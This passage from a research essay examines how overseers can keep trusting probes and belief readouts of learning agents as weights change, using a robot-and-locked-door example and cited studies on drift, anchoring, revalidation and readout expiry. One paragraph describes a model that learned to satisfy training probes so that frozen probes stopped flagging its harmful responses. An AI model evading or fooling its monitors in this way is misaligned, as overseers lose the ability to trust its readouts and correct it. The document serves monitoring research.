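If the engineer still has a source of true labels, such as the simulator, they can keep training on the belief loss while the agent learns from reward. This keeps the head matched to the trunk and also counteracts erosion, which realignment cannot do.

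The increase in Pythia-160M's next-token loss is easier to judge as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The increase of 0.010 nats for 64 words, which may not be real, corresponds to a 1 percent rise in perplexity, and the increase of 0.14 to 0.20 nats for 512 words corresponds to a rise of 15 to 22 percent.

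The drop in performance also depended on the kind of fact and head. When the heads' loss had a weight of only 0.03, probes could still identify the word eight tokens back with 95 percent accuracy, and performance did not measurably drop. A nonlinear head made the 64 words about as readable as a linear one did, but worsened performance by about 0.09 nats. Many of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

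Supervision can also do harm that doesn't show up in the next-token loss. In Dingeto's synthetic stories, training heads for only some of the facts made the others harder to read, lowering their scores from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. Dingeto did not find this effect in Pythia.

Labels for every training step may be too expensive, so Dingeto also tried applying the heads' loss at every tenth step of the fine-tuning that otherwise eroded the supervised words. The table shows scores for fresh probes after 2,000 steps.

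| Training | Supervised words, group 1 | Supervised words, group 2 | Word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.983 | 0.992 | 99.1% |
| Heads' loss at every tenth step | 0.849 | 0.900 | 89.1% |
| No heads' loss | 0.789 | 0.812 | 16.9% |
| Control model that never had heads | 0.770 | 0.793 | 13.6% |

The result is less impressive relative to the control model. By that measure, supervision at every tenth step preserved 88 percent of the heads' benefit for the word eight tokens back, but only 37 and 54 percent for the two groups of words. The scores were roughly stable from step 250 onwards, so readability seems to have settled at a lower level. This was a single run, and Dingeto did not separately measure its effect on the next-token loss.

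Less frequent supervision works somewhat like a smaller λ, because the belief loss has less influence on the average update. In the earlier one-weight trunk example, training settles at φ = λ/(1 + λ). Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 lowers φ from 0.5 to 0.09, so the trunk keeps some of the encoding, but much less.

For the robot, the equivalent would be spending one training episode in ten in the simulator. But if a red lamp still means "locked" there, the labels contradict what the robot learns in the building. The robot might learn to tell the two places apart, and the head could then stay accurate in the simulator while failing in the building. The engineer would have to update the simulator to match the building.

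### Holding the old hidden states in place

Anchoring tries to prevent drift by penalising the trunk for moving its hidden states. Si and Qin tested this on an image classifier that learned a series of tasks with replay. They stored its hidden states for a fixed set of images from the first task, then trained it on later tasks with the loss

L = L_replay + λ_a·D,

where D is the average squared distance between the current and stored hidden states, divided by the average squared length of the stored ones. The penalty itself needs no labels.

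Stronger anchoring reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task stable, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. Si and Qin therefore see a trade-off between stable representations and further learning. They also note that the penalty may have restricted learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that a different form of anchoring might lower accuracy on new tasks less.

The penalty could apply only to changes in the head's output, (w·(h′ − h))², so that the hidden state can still move parallel to the head's boundary. Si and Qin did not test this version.

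Either kind of anchor can also preserve an outdated belief. In the lamp example, the penalty keeps the first number at +1 for red lamps while the robot learns from reward to treat those doors as unlocked. Training can satisfy both by reversing the policy's weight on that number. The robot then heads for the door while the belief head still outputs "locked".

### Labels from fixed rules

When a fixed rule can compute a fact from the agent's observations, an engineer can produce labels for that fact indefinitely. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this idea in models that learn from one group of patients after another to predict outcomes such as death in hospital.

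They trained a small decision tree on the first group and then froze it. The tree asks up to four questions about a patient's record, and each endpoint, or leaf, corresponds to a rule such as "over 60 with high blood pressure". A neural network learns to predict the patient's leaf, and a final layer predicts the outcome from the network's leaf probabilities. The network and the final layer keep learning as new groups arrive, using stored records from earlier patients as well. The frozen tree supplies the correct leaf for every new patient, so concept labels are always available.

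Across the data sets, the network's most likely leaf matched the tree's in 81 to 91 percent of cases. In a comparison of variants, agreement was 89 percent for the full method, 69 percent when Cho and colleagues grew a new tree for each group, and 60 percent when they removed the loss for predicting leaves. That loss did not appear to hurt the medical predictions, since without it the AUC on earlier groups of heart patients fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

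The agreement figures should be read with caution. The heart-disease data had only 180 training patients, and each leaf had to contain at least 50, so the tree for that data could have at most three leaves. The paper also describes the variant without the leaf loss as λ = 0, but λ multiplies the outcome loss in its formula, so the exact set-up is unclear.

The method doesn't solve the problem for hidden facts, because its rules describe only what the model can observe. For the robot, a rule can supply the label "the lamp is red" or "the door clicked", but not "the door is locked". The label "the lamp is red" means the same thing in every building, so it is useful for checking what evidence the hidden state contains. The engineer could add a formula that turns this evidence into a probability, such as 0.75 after a click. But that formula would describe the engineer's assumptions about the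 building and could become outdated if the locks or the caretaker's habits changed.

### Explanations that kept up with behaviour

A readout that keeps learning may stay valid even when its labels are out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis et al., 2026) found this in language models trained to explain their own answers. In the main task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "Hint: A", and then had to explain how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers could find the correct explanation by running the model with and without the hint.

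They created the explanation labels once, from the original model's answers, and kept them fixed. The training loss was

L = L_explanation + λ·L_behaviour,

where L_behaviour penalises answers that differ from the original model's. Training still changed some answers, so some labels no longer described what the model did. On held-out questions, the explanations nevertheless matched the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When the two called for different explanations and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the current behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent in a task about judging people's conduct and 63 percent in one about refusing requests.

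In this comparison, without the behaviour loss, the model's answers changed more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt to another and measured how this shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the behaviour loss, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 before any explanation training. This suggests that the explanations had come to rely on much of the same computation as the answers.

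The explanations also tracked behaviour that the model learned from other data. While explanation training continued on ordinary questions, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions full of invented words, without explanations. The model then explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5 percent of these questions and on 79.8 percent of new nonsense questions. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions predicted this behaviour only at chance level. Explanations tracked changes caused by more realistic training data too, including ordinary chats and examples of refusals.

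This result shows that fixed labels do not always produce a stale readout. It does not show that a readout survives label withdrawal, because the explanation loss ran throughout and the weights that produced the explanations kept learning. The missing test would stop explanation training while the model continued to learn other behaviour. The explanations were also about the model's own answers, not the probability of a hidden fact.

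The effect also did not appear at the lowest learning rate or when the researchers trained only small LoRA adapters. In a separate experiment, they regenerated the labels at every step from the model's current behaviour and deliberately made some of them wrong. The explanations tracked current behaviour when at least 70 percent of the labels were right, but not when 60 percent or fewer were. High learning rates complicate this result because they moved the model further from its fixed labels yet strengthened the effect. Guo and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

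The experiment with regenerated labels gives some support for training a robot's belief head on its actions, since those labels also came from current behaviour and the model tolerated many errors in them. However, the 70 percent threshold comes from one model and one task, and the errors were random. A robot that always avoids a corridor because the floor is slippery would produce systematic errors, and a belief head trained on its choices could learn to report the doors there as locked.

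## What remains of the legibility that supervision gave

A repaired readout is useful to an overseer, the person responsible for an agent in use, only if they can find out how well the repair worked. *Legibility* here means an overseer's ability to learn what the agent believes from a readout with a known error rate.

Knowing the error rate matters as much as keeping it low. An overseer who knows that a yes-or-no readout is always wrong can reverse every answer and learn what the agent believes. Suppose a robot believes that half the doors are locked, and its readout errs equally often in both directions. At an error rate of 5 percent, an overseer who sees the answer "locked" can be 95 percent sure that the robot believes the door is locked. At 50 percent, they learn nothing from the answer. If they know only that the rate is between the two, they can't tell how far to trust the answer.

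During belief supervision, labels both train the readout and measure its errors. After the labels are withdrawn, the readout may stay accurate for months, but the agent still becomes less legible because nobody can tell that the readout is accurate.

### From past accuracy to present belief

An overseer who relies on a supervised readout in deployment is making this argument:

1. The readout was accurate on labelled data.
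2. It was accurate because it read the agent's belief.
3. Further learning has preserved the relation between the readout and the belief.
4. Therefore, the readout reports the agent's belief now.

Doubts about the premises compound. Suppose the overseer is 95 percent sure that the readout was accurate. If it was, they are 80 percent sure that the accuracy came from the belief, and if both are true, they are 70 percent sure that further learning preserved the relation. They can then be only 53 percent sure (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7) that all three premises hold.

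A readout's past accuracy is measured on labelled cases held out of training. The result applies only to similar cases, read at the same point in the agent's decision. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b play a grid game with a key and a locked door. They fitted probes to its hidden states just before and just after its written reasoning. On held-out states, accuracy for whether the agent had the key fell from 100 percent before the reasoning to 89.5 percent after it, and accuracy for whether the door was open fell from 100 to 88.6 percent. The model's weights did not change, and the full grid was always in view.

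Labels alone can't establish that the readout's accuracy came from the robot's belief, because they record facts about the door. Suppose the readout is right about the lock at 95 percent of doors, and the robot's own yes-or-no belief is right at 90 percent. The two then differ at between 5 and 15 percent of doors, depending on how often they are wrong at the same door. The readout matches a mistaken belief only when the readout is wrong too. Since it is wrong half as often as the robot, it can reveal at most half of the robot's mistakes, and it reveals none if their errors never coincide. A readout that is more accurate than the agent must therefore misreport some of the agent's mistaken beliefs, which are the ones an overseer most wants to see.

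The agent's actions give better evidence. Okcu and colleagues define the *belief-action gap* as the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the agent took, both computed under the decoded belief. Suppose the readout gives a 0.75 probability that door A is locked. Going back is worth 10 if the door is unlocked and −2 if it is locked, while the long way round is worth 3. Going back then has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1, so if the robot goes back, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. Either the readout is wrong, the policy doesn't act on the belief, or the overseer has misjudged what the robot values.

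In the grid game, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes became less accurate. The comparison is weak because the researchers inferred the model's values separately for each stage, so the two scales may differ. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of held-out actions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves.

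Other results from the same study are harder to dismiss. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said the way was blocked. Giving it the reasoning text from a different decision strongly redirected its choice, but editing hidden states that the probes could read well had only a limited effect. An overseer with those probes would know what information the model had but not what it would do.

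The remaining premise, that further learning preserved the relation, is true by construction if the weights haven't changed. Otherwise the overseer needs a test on the current trunk, since nearly half of Duan's frozen monitors lost a substantial amount of AUC after fine-tuning. What the overseer can claim depends on how much of the argument they have established:

| Established | Claim |
|---|---|
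| Past accuracy | The readout tracked the lock in the simulator when the labels stopped. |
| Past accuracy that came from the belief | The readout reported the robot's belief in the simulator when the labels stopped. |
| Past accuracy and a recent labelled test | The readout tracks the lock now, but it may not report what the robot believes. |
| All three premises | The readout reports the robot's belief now. |

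If past accuracy is our only evidence, we know only how well the readout matched the state of the door in the past. We can still use it to decide which doors to check, but it can't establish what the robot believes.

### Beliefs that come from the task alone

An overseer could instead fit a probe to an *emergent belief*, one that the agent forms because its task requires it. Labels never shaped this agent's trunk, so it has no surplus readability to lose when they stop. Losing the belief would also reduce its reward, so further learning tends to preserve it. However, the belief may be hard to read from the start, and there may be no label for it. The robot might not represent "door A is locked" separately, but as part of how much trouble the corridor will be, which also depends on the distance and its battery level.

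Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents with and without a supervised head. The agents explored small grid worlds with hidden rules and saw only a 5 × 5 window. The head predicted a short text about the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory, and the simulator supplied most of the labels. At 40 points in training, the researchers measured how easily a newly trained probe could extract various facts from the hidden state. With the full set of labels, the stage of the plan and whether the target was in view became steadily easier to read. With reward alone, target visibility remained hard to read, and the stage of the plan became no easier to read.

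This comparison probably exaggerates how unreadable emergent beliefs are. The agents trained on reward alone did worse on many of the 60 tasks, and an agent that rarely completes a subgoal gains little from tracking the next one. Labels did not guarantee readability either, since target visibility was also not readable in agents trained only on the goal and subgoal lines.

Supervision may not make a belief more robust either. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested a belief layer in agents that guess a hidden value from noisy observations and can accept a penalty to wait for more. One version learned from reward alone. Another was also trained towards the correct posterior belief, which the simulator can compute, rather than towards the hidden value itself. At noise levels seen in training, their average returns were nearly equal,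 at 0.919 and 0.921. Under stronger noise, the supervised version scored 0.634 and the other 0.650. With three random seeds and a standard deviation of about 0.015, the difference could be chance.

Labels also make only the facts they cover easier to read. When Dingeto monitored claims about words that had never had heads, the monitor's AUC was 0.66 in the model trained with heads and 0.70 in the control. An overseer who wants to read another fact has to choose it before training or rely on the task to make it readable.

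Two studies followed emergent beliefs through long training. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained six-layer transformers to predict what expert agents would do and see next in a 7 × 7 grid. The experts pursued subgoals that were not labeled in the data. At five points between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps, the researchers fitted new linear probes for the current subgoal at every layer. Accuracy was about 30 percent in the early layers and rose to about 50 percent around the middle of the network. Even a probe that read the belief perfectly would not reach 100 percent accuracy, because the start of a path often fits several subgoals.

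Near the output layer, the probes did worse on models trained beyond 100,000 steps. Yet longer training generally made the models' internal representation more useful for steering them through new tasks. The belief apparently remained in the network but became harder to read near the output, where a belief head usually sits. Overseers may therefore have to search for an emergent belief, as Luo and colleagues did by fitting a probe at each layer and reporting the best test score. Picking the best of several scores slightly overstates how well the probe works, so overseers need another set of labels to learn its error rate.

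The other study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained its Sokoban agent on 250 million transitions and fitted new probes after every million of the first 50 million. The agent's representations of its plans largely emerged early and then improved slightly. The correct labels changed during training because they describe the agent's own behavior. The probes therefore need refitting, but an overseer could keep collecting labels for them by watching the agent.

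Both studies kept the task the same, which is the best case for preservation. They also used new probes each time, so the results support the claim that useful beliefs last, but not that an old readout would keep working. The most promising targets for supervision are facts the agent already needs for its task. Labels can make those facts easier to read, and the task then rewards keeping them. For a fact the task never requires, like the lock on door B, neither approach offers lasting legibility without more labels.

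### Stopping learning at deployment

If the engineers freeze the agent's weights at deployment, the overseer can claim that the error rate from the last test still applies in similar situations.

A real building may not be similar enough. Behdin and colleagues note that robots trained in simulation often fail on real hardware, where friction, camera images and sensor delays differ. Xiao's experiment showed a related problem in the agent without belief labels. When the noise increased, its calibration error (the average mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.025 to 0.160, even though its weights stayed fixed. That error is in the agent's own guesses, but a readout of its belief would depend on the same unfamiliar observations, so the readout's error rate could change too.

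Freezing the robot still removes one of the two sources of change, leaving only the building. Labels also stay useful for longer. If the building is fairly stable, 20 random checks a month add up to 240 in a year, all of the same trunk and readout. For an error rate near 10 percent, that cuts the standard error from 6.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Freezing suits jobs where a wrong reading does more harm than an outdated route.

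### Learning in batches

Engineers can instead train a copy of the agent, test its readouts, and release it only if they pass. The overseer can then state an error rate for a specific version, for example "this release's readout was wrong in 5 percent of these cases". Duan recommends revalidating the monitor by default after any fine-tuning, trying label-free realignment first if it needs repair, and retraining it with labels if it is still stale. Behdin and colleagues want developers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". This may help the agent learn, but it leaves the overseer without a fixed system to which an error rate would apply.

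Revalidation has to test the readout where the overseer will use it. In 12 of Duan's cells, fine-tuning lowered the AUC of monitors that read the model's response by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for monitors that read the prompt. A test on prompts alone would have missed most of that loss.

A more serious objection is that a release can pass every test in the simulator and still fail in the building. Engineers may also keep adjusting and retesting a failed release until it passes by luck. The 67-case test described earlier has an 11 percent chance of missing a fall in accuracy from 95 to 85 percent. If engineers test five revisions that don't improve the readout, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.89⁵, or 44 percent.

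Both problems have remedies. Each test can include randomly chosen doors from the building, and a release that fails can be given a larger test next time. Meanwhile the previous version stays in service, so a failure delays the update but doesn't force the overseer to rely on an untested readout. This policy supports the strongest claim about one of the lock's beliefs that can be made while the lock keeps learning.

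### Learning continuously with occasional labels

When the trunk changes every hour, the overseer can only claim an average error rate over some recent period. Suppose they check ten random doors a day, the error rate is around 10 percent, and drift adds 0.2 points a day. A longer period gives more labels but a more outdated average:

| Period | Labels | Standard error | Average lags current rate by |
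|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70 | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 30 days | 300 | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 60 days | 600 | 1.2 points | 6.0 points |

The overseer has to trade one kind of error for the other, and the right choice depends on a rate of drift they don't know. If the agent were frozen and the building stable, there would be no lag, so more labels would always help.

Drift can also be sudden. Dingeto's model lost most of its extra readability soon after the heads were removed, and an overseer with ten labels a day could easily act on bad readings before discovering such a drop. This is the best reason to reject continuous learning wherever a wrong reading could cause serious harm.

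Defenders can answer that an agent can keep producing some labels itself. In the agents that Nasir and colleagues trained, the label for the last action came from the agent's own record. The label for whether that action had helped was "closer" if the critic's estimate of future reward rose. An agent that keeps its critic can produce this second label anywhere. The label also describes the agent's own estimate, including its mistakes, which is what a belief readout should report. However, the method can't produce labels for the lock.

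Frequent refitting can also keep up with large changes if labels are available. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes updated during fine-tuning turned by up to about 90° from their original direction. A frozen probe stopped flagging harmful responses, although those responses remained separable from benign ones in the hidden states. The model was learning to satisfy the probes, so this was a harsher test than ordinary learning.

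Behdin and colleagues advise operators to keep a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. To keep the agent's beliefs readable, the fallback has to be a copy of the whole agent saved at its last successful test, because the old readout may not fit the new trunk. With that fallback, continuous learning is defensible for beliefs that keep receiving new labels automatically, and for readings used only to decide what to examine more closely.

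### A readout with an expiry date

An overseer may want a readout even if they expect it to go stale, because it can be useful before then. Laboratories likewise use scales whose calibration certificates will expire.

For a learning agent, the limit on how long a readout is trusted should be a number of updates rather than a date. Suppose the readout starts with an error rate of 5 percent, the overseer can tolerate 15 percent, and the rate never rose by more than one percentage point per thousand updates in past tests. The readout then expires after 10,000 updates. This assumes that future learning will degrade the readout no faster than past learning did, so a new task or a higher learning rate should end the period early.

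Readings from before the limit also remain useful afterwards. If the robot blocks a fire exit in June, investigators can look up what it believed about the door at the time, even if the readout has been useless since July. They need the log, the version of the agent and the results of the last test to do this.

People may keep using an expired readout because its answers look as definite as before. An overseer under pressure may prefer a doubtful number to none, and may have dropped other checks while the readout worked. The simplest safeguard is for the software to count updates and blank the display at the limit, since a busy operator is unlikely to ignore a number still on the screen.
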